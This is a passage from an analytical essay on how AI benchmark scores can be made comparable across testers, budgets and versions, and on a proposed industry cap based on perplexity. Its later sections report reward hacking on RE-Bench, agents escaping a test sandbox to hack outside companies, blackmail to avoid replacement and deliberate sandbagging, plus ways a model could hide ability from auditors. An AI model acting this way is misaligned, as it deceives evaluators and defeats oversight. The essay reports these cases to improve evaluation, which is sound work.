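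Real users can improve the scaffold and prompts as well as spend more. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. It also notes that attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing. A test may draw out much more of a model's capability than an amateur could, but no more than a well-funded team could.

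A very large margin also has a drawback for ordinary customers, because a model that succeeds with 100 million tokens may be no use to someone who can afford only one million. McFadyen and colleagues consider both ends of the curve informative. The high end shows what people with large resources could achieve, and the low end shows what is available to almost anyone.

### Matched budgets over a wide range

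McFadyen and colleagues propose that testers who track progress over time give models the same protocol and compare them at matched budgets over a large shared range, or explicitly account for any differences. For A and B, this means publishing both curves. A customer with a budget of one million tokens would choose A, while a government concerned about attackers with ten million would see that B is more capable at that budget. Coin graders similarly turn a coin under the lamp to see it at different angles.

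Testers still have to choose whether to match tokens, spending or time. If B's tokens cost five times as much as A's, the money that buys ten million tokens for A buys only two million for B. On the curves above, B would score about 42.5%, and A would lead with 45%. Matching tokens is useful for studying how models respond to more computing, but a buyer would learn more from matched spending. Matching time gives a third comparison, since a faster model can produce more text in the same 120 minutes.

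Evaluators must also decide how to divide the token budget among runs. With one million tokens in total, ten short runs were more likely than one long run to produce a correct answer on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, one long run was better until the total reached about nine million tokens. A shared division that suits one benchmark may therefore suit another poorly.

The low end of the curve is less certain if testers take it from the early part of long runs. METR notes that someone with a day to work may plan differently from someone with a week. A model that knew it had only one million tokens might submit a simple answer sooner. METR recommends telling models their budget but considers the size of the effect unclear. Testers could measure it by running a sample of tasks separately with small budgets.

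Matched budgets also don't settle the original dispute over scaffolds and prompts. *ISO-Bench*'s design suggests addressing this by reporting one result with a shared scaffold and another with the scaffold each developer provides. Early American Coppers similarly gives coins separate grades for wear and overall condition. A lead in both results would be stronger evidence that B is better. If B leads only with its developer's scaffold, readers know to ask whether they will be using it.

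The longest runs account for most of the cost. At an average of $10 per run, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, and a second scaffold would roughly double that. Longer tasks need far more tokens. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a week needs billions. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

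Some of that spending would achieve little, just as the extra tokens achieved little on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI reports that France's national institute for AI evaluation recommends starting with light tests and going deeper where the first results justify it. AISI is also trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. Until such predictions prove reliable, testers will need at least some expensive runs on new models.

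## What does comparability require besides fixed conditions?

Two scores can fail to be comparable even when the token budgets were the same. The tests may measure different abilities, two testers may apply the same instructions differently, or someone may have changed the benchmark between evaluations. Diamond and coin graders have faced all these problems, and specialists in school exams have formally defined when scores on two different tests are interchangeable.

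### When can one test stand in for another?

Examiners rarely manage to make two versions of an exam equally hard, so they convert scores on one version into equivalent scores on the other. This is called *equating*. In 2000 Neil Dorans and Paul Holland, specialists in educational testing, described five requirements for treating the converted scores as interchangeable. The table applies these requirements to two versions of an AI benchmark.

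| Requirement | Meaning | How two versions of a benchmark could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same ability | Models can look up published solutions in only one version |
| Equal reliability | Both tests measure it equally precisely | One version has 50 questions and the other 200 |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other version and back returns the original score | Testers use a statistical prediction as the conversion |
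| Equity | Nobody has reason to prefer one version | A weak model is more likely to pass the short version by luck |
| Population invariance | The conversion is the same whichever group it is based on | A conversion based on one developer's models is wrong for another's |

Coin grades can fail the first requirement, since no conversion could make technical and market grades interchangeable.

Symmetry is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a group of models averages 60 on the old version, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, and 50 on the new version, with a standard deviation of 15. Linear equating matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from the average:

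y = 50 + (15 / 10) × (x − 60).

Suppose a model scores 70 on the old version of a test, and a conversion formula turns that into 65 on the new version. The reverse formula turns 65 back into 70. A statistical prediction also multiplies the score's distance from the average by the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the correlation is 0.8, the predicted new score is 62, and predicting back from 62 gives 66.4, which is 3.6 points below the model's original score.

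Equity is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose a model answers 60% of a certain kind of question correctly in the long run and needs 70% to pass. It has about a 10% chance of passing a 50-question test, but only about a 0.2% chance of passing a 200-question test. Its developer would prefer the short test, even though the model's expected score is the same on both. The statistician Frederic Lord showed in 1980 that strict equity is possible only if both tests are free of random error or are so alike that their scores need no conversion, so in practice examiners can only approximate it.

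Scores on the original version of SWE-bench Pro can't be reliably converted into scores on the corrected version. Models that were good at guessing the original's unstated requirements would gain less from the corrections than models that followed the instructions literally, so a conversion based on one group could be wrong for the other. To compare an old model with a new one, testers have to run both on the corrected version. The changes to Terminal-Bench are easier to handle because testers can compare scores on the tasks that stayed the same.

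AI testers have one advantage over examiners when they compare two versions of a test, because a model that keeps no memory between runs can take both under the same conditions. A student who takes both may be tired or better prepared the second time.

### Master stones and archived models

Diamond graders judge colour by placing a diamond beside *master stones*, diamonds with agreed colour grades, and finding where it fits among them. GIA's colour scale runs from D (colourless) to Z (light yellow or brown). GIA's master stones each mark the lightest edge of their grade, so a diamond with slightly more colour than the G stone but less than the H stone is a G. A change of lamp affects the master stones as well as the diamond, so it distorts the comparison less than it would a judgement from memory. Clarity is harder to grade this way because inclusions differ in size, position and kind, although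 GIA keeps reference diamonds for haze.

PCGS's founders also wanted reference objects. One of them recalls in a short history of the company that they held many meetings before it opened and developed a "grading set". They expected 3,000 coins a month but received 18,000 in the first month and 35,000 in the second. With so many coins to grade, an agreed set would have helped new graders learn the founders' standard. But PCGS's later grading of some series showed that the set did not keep the standard fixed. A reference coin prevents drift only if graders keep comparing new coins with it and accept the result.

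The nearest equivalent in AI would be an archived model that testers run again with each new version of a test. Suppose an archived model scored 60% on version 1 in 2025. In 2026, testers run it on both versions, and it scores 57% on version 1 and 52% on version 2. If these differences are larger than chance would produce, the three-point drop on version 1 must come from the software or computers, because the model and tasks are the same. The further five-point drop on version 2 comes from the new tasks. A new model that scores 70% on version 2 is 18 points ahead of the archived model, but comparing it with the 2025 score would show a lead of only ten.

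Testers would need several archived models, from different developers and of different strengths, because the new tasks might be unusually hard for any one model. Archived models would also help detect *contamination*, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. A model archived before the questions were published cannot have been trained on them. If newer models do much better on the published questions than on fresh ones of the same kind, while the archived models do equally well on both, contamination is a likely reason.

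The main obstacle is that testers can reach many leading models only through their developers' services. A developer may withdraw a model or change how it runs, and outsiders cannot keep a copy. Testers can keep the weights of an open model (the numbers that training produces), but they must also preserve the software that runs it, because the way a model is hosted affects its scores. Fortunately, a reference model doesn't have to be among the best, just as a master stone doesn't have to be the most valuable diamond.

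A reference model has to be able to solve some of the tasks. Testers can't use a model that scores 1% on every new benchmark to tell which one is harder, so they would have to add stronger reference models from time to time and run them alongside the old ones. Each link between an old reference model and a new one adds error. If every link has an independent error of two points, the error after four links is 2 × √4, or four points.

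### Where the institutes' results differed

Reference objects can show that two testers disagree, but the testers still have to find out why. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes compared their tests using Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that their first scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than five percentage points, even though all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code and records, and found differences in their token limits and in how their software extracted the model's final answer. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for Britain.

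The institutes' results differed for another reason on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompt. No one had made an error. According to later guidance from the renamed International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), the right amount of elicitation depends on the purpose of the test.

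The Network's third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of nine members: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Network first published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

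Half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and people at the participating institutes judged the models' behaviour. France and South Korea also ran their own variations. Because Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, this half mostly measured whether people agree about a model's behaviour. It gives little evidence of whether separate laboratories would observe the same behaviour.

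Even so, the published results differ for what appear to be the same English runs. On ordinary requests that an agent could handle unsafely, Japan's appendix gives one model a pass rate of 28% (seven of 25 tasks), while Australia's gives 12% (three of 25). The report does not explain the difference, but it mentions that some annotators forced a pass or fail on unclear cases that others marked as impossible to assess. The two appendices agree exactly on several other results, so the annotators probably differed over a few difficult tasks.

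Two language models also judged the same runs. According to the report's summary, they disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Australia's appendix gives higher figures for Mandarin, with one judge disagreeing with people on 45% of fraud tasks and 65% of leakage tasks. Using a single automated judge would have made the scores more uniform but not more accurate.

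The other half of the exercise covered cybersecurity. The United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks from two benchmarks, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The three testers began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then each changed different settings. On the easier benchmark, one model passed some attempts and failed others on 45 of the 79 tasks, and the other model did so on 39. If two institutes had each made only one attempt at each of these tasks, their results would often have differed by chance alone.

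Some failures had nothing to do with the models. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. All the institutes could have reproduced that result because they all had the same faulty instructions.

A stricter test of reproducibility came in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes how the Singaporean and South Korean institutes each built their own software to run the same office tasks. Both tested the same three models, with the same criteria and the same language model as judge. The table shows the percentage of runs that met every criterion on the six scenarios Singapore designed. Correctness means the agent did the job, and safety means it handled private data properly.

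| Model | Correct, run by Singapore | Correct, run by South Korea | Safe, run by Singapore | Safe, run by South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3 | 41.7 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 100 | 98.3 |
| C | 50.0 | 43.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 |

Of the models tested, Model B was correct most often in Singapore's runs and least often in South Korea's. It was correct in 35 of 60 runs in one laboratory and 21 of 60 in the other, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. But it was by far the safest model in both. A buyer could therefore trust the safety comparison much more than the correctness comparison, though both came from the same test.

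The institutes had deliberately left some differences between their systems to see whether these affected the findings. In Singapore's system the agent talked directly with a simulated user, while in South Korea's it had to call a tool to ask the user a question. The tools and the limits on run length also differed. Because the systems differed in all these ways at once, the results don't show which difference hurt Model B's performance.

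A counting rule made another difference look larger than it was. On the six South Korean scenarios, Singapore left out runs that hit its limit and reported that Model B was fully correct in 74.5% of the remaining 55. South Korea had no such runs and reported 66.7%. If Singapore had counted the five excluded runs as failures, its figure would have been 68.3%, almost the same as South Korea's.

### These questions, or questions like them?

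The margin of error on a published score of 83% can refer to two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes them. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have included.

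The difference depends on where the variation in the results comes from. Let B be the variance between questions, which is large if a model finds some much harder than others. Let W be the average variance within a question, which is large if the model often gives a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. For n questions with K runs each, a simple version of the calculation is

variance for these questions = W / (nK)

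variance for questions like them = B / n + W / (nK).

More runs reduce only the part that contains W, so testers need more questions to reduce B / n. For example, two invented models both average 83% on 100 questions. The steady model gets the same 83 right on every run, while the erratic one has an 83% chance of getting each question right. The table gives their 95% margins of error in percentage points.

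| What the score describes | Runs per question | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| These questions | 1 | 0 | 7.4 |
| These questions | 10 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Questions like them | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Questions like them | 10 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

If a tester repeats the steady model's test ten times and gets exactly 83% each time, the score is very precise for those 100 questions, but a different set of 100 could easily give 78% or 88%. The Coin World test, which used 15 mostly damaged coins, had a similar limitation.

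Keller and colleagues analysed results from 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives a real example of the contrast between the invented models. The tested models averaged about 83% both on questions about small tables of data and on questions about whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on the table questions were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but varied more from one question to another. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic questions, and extra questions would help more with the table questions.

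To estimate the two kinds of variation, Keller and colleagues used *generalized linear mixed models*. In a simple model of this kind, the chance p of a right answer depends on the AI model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d.

This method can give narrower margins than a plain average, but it needs more assumptions about the questions. It also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry was particularly hard for the AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels did not predict well which questions were hard for the models. Using those labels to make two versions of the test equally difficult would therefore be risky.

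Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who wants to know which model is better at science in general needs to use the wider margin of error for generalized accuracy, which may be too wide to tell the models apart.

### Versions, drift and tests that nearly every model passes

A reader who knows that a GIA report dates from 1965 can look up how the laboratory treated graining at the time. To interpret an AI score in the same way, the reader would need to know the versions of the benchmark, model, scaffold and scorer. The scorer is easy to overlook, but if it is a language model and its developer updates it, the scoring may become stricter or more lenient while the questions and instructions stay the same, much as a coin service's standard can drift. Testers could check for this by having each new scorer re-mark a fixed set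 of old answers with agreed marks.

A benchmark also stops separating models once it is *saturated*, meaning that nearly every model scores close to full marks. The formula above shows why. Suppose two models differ in ability by 0.5, and all the questions are equally hard. If the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 62%, and about 125 questions are enough for that gap to match the usual 95% margin of error. If the questions are so easy that the weaker model scores 98%, the stronger one scores 98.8%. The difference in ability is the same, but testers now need about 2,000 questions to detect it. Errors in the answer key also matter more, because one error per 100 questions could hide a gap of 0.8 points.

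GIA merged grades for laboratory-grown diamonds because most of them fell within a narrow range. When AI models bunch together near the top of a benchmark, testers usually switch to a harder one, which separates the new models but makes their scores hard to compare with those of older models. To link the two benchmarks, testers need to run the same models on both while the old one still separates them. Once every model scores 98% or 99% on the old benchmark, the differences between their scores are mostly noise, and the old benchmark no longer meets the requirement that both tests be equally reliable.

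Testers can still use a saturated benchmark to check their own work. The three institutes in the 2024 exercise knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, but they wanted to learn about the process of joint testing. When a strong model scores only 89.9% on problems that should be easy for it, the testers have good reason to suspect their own software.

### What has to accompany a score

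Most scores are published without the information a reader would need to compare them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, company blogs and other sources that use incompatible formats. One source may call a model "gpt-4", another "gpt-4-0613" and a third "OpenAI GPT-4", so software has to work out whether the names refer to the same model before it can compare the scores.

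Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or prompt, that another tester would need to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues collected these records automatically, so some of the missing settings may appear in an appendix that their software did not read. A reader comparing many models would still have the same difficulty finding them.

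In the study, 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had a score from only one party, so nobody can tell how well two testers would agree on them. Where several organisations had reported results on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Testers may be more likely to repeat a result that looks suspicious, and some presumably chose different settings on purpose, so this doesn't mean that half of all published scores are wrong.

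Reuel and colleagues propose a common record that shows what each score refers to. For example, the record for a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" would identify the 500-problem version, the part of it that the tester used and the scoring rule. It also shows whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. Evaluators can leave fields blank, which makes the record easier to adopt but means readers may not get the settings they need.

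NIST is drafting advice for evaluators to follow before they fill in such a record. In January 2026 it published AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a suitable benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft treats comparability as one of several aims in designing a test, along with controlling costs and getting good performance from the model. These aims can conflict, since the cheapest test has few questions and runs each only once.

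The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. In their study of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while a combined measure of consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failure improved only slightly. They also support the draft's suggestion that testers publish full transcripts and results for individual questions. With those, an outsider could recalculate a score after removing a faulty task, which is impossible with only the average.

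### Who runs the test

A complete report is less reassuring if its author profits from a high score. PCGS sold the grades it advertised as objective, and AI developers likewise publish scores for models they sell. Even honest developers can choose which benchmarks to report and how much effort to put into elicitation.

In the summer of 2026 NIST started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a programme in which it runs the tests itself. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and developers submit models. NIST runs every model on the same data, scores it the same way and plans to publish the results with measures of uncertainty. Because the data are secret, developers cannot train on the test questions. GIA's graders similarly work without knowing who owns a stone.

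NIST's AITE programme began with three tests and results from a single model, so it could not compare models at first. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* list the test subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. It hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, which might allow some broader conclusions.

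Outsiders cannot look for mistakes in secret test data. Dan and colleagues could correct SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. If a secret test had as many faults, NIST and the organisation that supplied the data would have to find them alone. NIST could reduce the risk of missing faults by letting a few independent reviewers see the data under an agreement not to share it, or by publishing old questions when it replaces them.

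Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expects its model to do badly can stay away. Readers of the leaderboard can't tell whether a missing model would have failed or was never considered for entry. Coin buyers have the same problem with a coin that lacks a CAC sticker.

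## What can a fixed AI test miss, and what follows if a limit is tied to it?

A diamond's owner may have drilled it or filled a crack before grading, but the stone doesn't react to being examined. An AI model may act differently when it recognises a test. It may also have learned the test questions during training, or get full marks without doing the task. Fixed conditions don't prevent these problems and can make them worse, because the longer a test stays the same, the more of it ends up in training data.

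### When the model affects its own grade

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) looked for signs of training on the test in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They gave models a bug description from SWE-bench Verified and asked which file needed fixing, without showing them the project's files. The best result was 76% correct, compared with 53% on bugs from projects outside the benchmark. The benchmark's projects are famous, so models may know them well without having seen the test. Either way, a benchmark score probably overstates how well a model would do on unfamiliar code.

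In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reports that it caught OpenAI's o3 exploiting the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks. On HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks, it caught o3 doing so in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). METR says the likely reason is that the model could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. Other differences between the tasks may also explain the gap, but the result suggests that the protocol should specify how much of the scorer a model can see.

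A more serious case followed a year later. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had left a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that testers can't assume a run took place under the conditions they wrote down.

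A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 managed email at a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was hiding an affair. In one version, researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was a test. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not assign the belief at random, so the belief may not explain the whole gap.

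That experiment tested conduct, but in a capability test the similar worry is that a model does badly on purpose. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reported in December 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of a set of multiplication problems right when it had reason to do well. It got 34% when a document in its files indicated that its developers would remove its skill at arithmetic if it scored above 50%. The model is old and the situation contrived, but the result makes low scores harder to interpret. A high score is evidence of ability if the scoring is sound, while a low score may come from inability, poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance.

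### What short, automatically scored tasks leave out

The steady and erratic models described earlier both score 83%. If the steady model can do a task, its owner can use it for that task every day. The erratic model has an 83% chance each time, so it gets through five days without a failure only 0.83⁵, or 39%, of the time. This difference would matter a great deal to a hospital, but it might matter little to an attacker who needs to succeed only once and can tell when that has happened.

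*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures to use alongside average accuracy. They cover whether repeated runs agree, whether small changes in the conditions cause failures, whether a model's confidence predicts its success, and how much harm its failures do. In the paper's study of 14 models, which the Princeton researchers cited to NIST, reliability improved much less than accuracy. A limit based on accuracy alone could therefore treat two models alike when only one is reliable enough to work unattended.

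Automatic scoring also restricts testers to tasks where a program can recognise success. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor et al., 2026) argues for adding a few long, messy tasks in real settings and having people read the records closely. In the first such task, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. A single success can't support a success rate or a ranking, and Apple could change its review process before anyone repeated the test. But it shows that an agent could handle the whole job, including steps that no benchmark had isolated.

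Long tasks in real settings can also expose failures that fixed tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it learned. The old tests may have been repeatable, but nobody had designed them for a model that worked for so long.

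Benchmarks are getting longer too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Those tasks still have checkable answers. The paper also reported improvement on work that is hard to score, but those measurements are less exact.

These gaps matter more once a score triggers an obligation. Many safety commitments take the form "if a model can do this, its developer must do that". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that such commitments rely on accurate evaluations. If a test misses an ability, the obligation tied to it never applies.

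### The proposal for a shared limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit of this kind for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable *superintelligence* (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

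The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of text, so tracking this one process is key to following progress. He wants developers to promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

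OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it paused its strongest models for a time in September after an agent escaped, and that this set it back against competitors. She also notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian researcher Stephen Downes (2026) more harshly called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the current text, though a measure has to exist before anyone can set a limit on it.

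### How perplexity works

A language model splits text into tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the model's *surprise* is −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one with probability 1/16 costs four. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = 2^(S / N), where S = −Σ log₂ pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, and S is the total surprise. A perplexity of 16 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as in a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often report its logarithm, S / N, called the *loss*. *Pretraining loss* is the loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It is measured before *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens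 the behaviour that earned a reward.

OpenAI's own figures, published with the essay, fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). These figures must be losses, though people call them perplexities. A perplexity can't be lower than 1, the value for a model that predicts every token with certainty.

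The choice of unit affects comparisons between developers. Suppose two models read the same 1,000-byte text (about 1,000 characters of English), and each has a total surprise of 800 bits. They predict the text equally well, but their developers use different *tokenizers*, the programs that split text into tokens.

| | Model with longer tokens | Model with shorter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprise | 800 bits | 800 bits |
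| Tokens | 200 | 250 |
| Surprise per token | 4 bits | 3.2 bits |
| Perplexity | 16 | about 9.2 |
| Surprise per byte | 0.8 bits | 0.8 bits |

A rule against perplexities below 12 would allow the first model and forbid the second. This is why the technical explainer *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns against comparing perplexities across vocabularies. Bits per byte avoids the problem because the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

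The same problem may affect OpenAI's own graph. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the graph doesn't correct for the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split text into fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise even if the model predicted the text just as well, so the graph would understate progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

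### What a common protocol would have to fix

Testers who agree to measure bits per byte must also agree on the text. A model trained mainly on programs will predict programs better than novels. The text must also be new, since a model that has memorised a passage can predict it almost perfectly. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text held back from training, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

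The measured loss also depends on how much preceding text the model sees. A model that reads a whole chapter before predicting the next word has more information than one that sees only the last paragraph, so a protocol has to specify how testers divide a long document. It also has to define when pretraining ends. Otherwise, a developer could move some of the pretraining into a later stage and report the loss measured before that stage.

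For now, every developer measures with its own code and data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the curve's shape with OpenAI's, but not its height. Developers could work around this by limiting each company relative to its own earlier models, but that would preserve the strongest company's existing lead.

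A shared test looks feasible. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make a dataset for all the leading developers. Vladimir Ivanov has already done something similar for models whose weights anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, he measured 19 models on web text, computer code and a miscellaneous set, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers. Results on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main finding hardly depended on which he used. This suggests the choice of text may matter less than Ord fears, at least for comparing open models.

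### Abilities that perplexity doesn't measure

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool, for instance for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The table gives figures from his reply, as reported by oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news page. A higher index means a more capable model.

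| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

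If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, the rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Mowshowitz reads the OpenAI graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss might therefore have let through nearly everything OpenAI released in that time except GPT-4.5. But pretraining has improved quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards, so a limit set today would restrict more than it would have then.

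Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would leave untouched. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, from two things:

index = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The coefficient c is the yearly gain between models whose base versions predict text equally well (that is, have the same perplexity). It was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group were gaining 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was about 52% as fast (35% to 75%). At that slower rate, a 20-point gain would take nearly three years instead of about a year and a half.

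Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models. I doubt it would slow progress that much for long, because the models he studied come from a period when developers could improve both stages of training. Under a cap, they would put more money and people into reinforcement learning.

The effect could also go the other way if reinforcement learning starts to yield less without better base models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build stronger systems despite the cap.

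One of Kaplan's objections is the shift towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks could make development more dangerous. The findings on scoring give this some support, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever the scorer accepts. If a scoring flaw that distorts a test result is also present in training, the model can learn to look for such flaws.

### When the developer wants a worse score

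A developer gains from a high score on an ordinary benchmark, much as a coin dealer who resubmits a coin hopes for a higher grade. If a limit on training is tied to the score, a developer that wants to keep training gains when its model appears less capable than it is. The developer then has less reason to train the model on the test text, which would bring the score closer to the limit, and more reason to make the model underperform deliberately.

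Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Any text with a Z would then contain a token with probability zero, so the model's perplexity on that text would be infinite.

In a subtler version, a model is trained to give ten of the 200 tokens in the earlier example far too little probability, which adds 20 bits of surprise to each. Total surprise rises from 800 to 1,000 bits, and surprise per byte from 0.8 to 1.0, although the model predicts the other 190 tokens as well as before. An auditor who saw only the average would think the model much weaker, but would notice the ten odd values at once if shown the surprise for each token.

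Auditors would therefore need access to more than a score. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any ability its developer had hidden. This further training is a form of elicitation, which perplexity had seemed to make unnecessary. Some cases would still be unclear. A developer might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and this could change the model's perplexity even if the developer didn't intend to deceive anyone.

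A cap also leaves developers free to discover better training methods and save them for later. If the cap were loosened, or someone stole the methods, capability could jump. Larsen and colleagues call this stored progress an *overhang* and would prefer a cap that also restricted research on pretraining methods. They add that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that the delay may still be worth it.

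### One measure or several?

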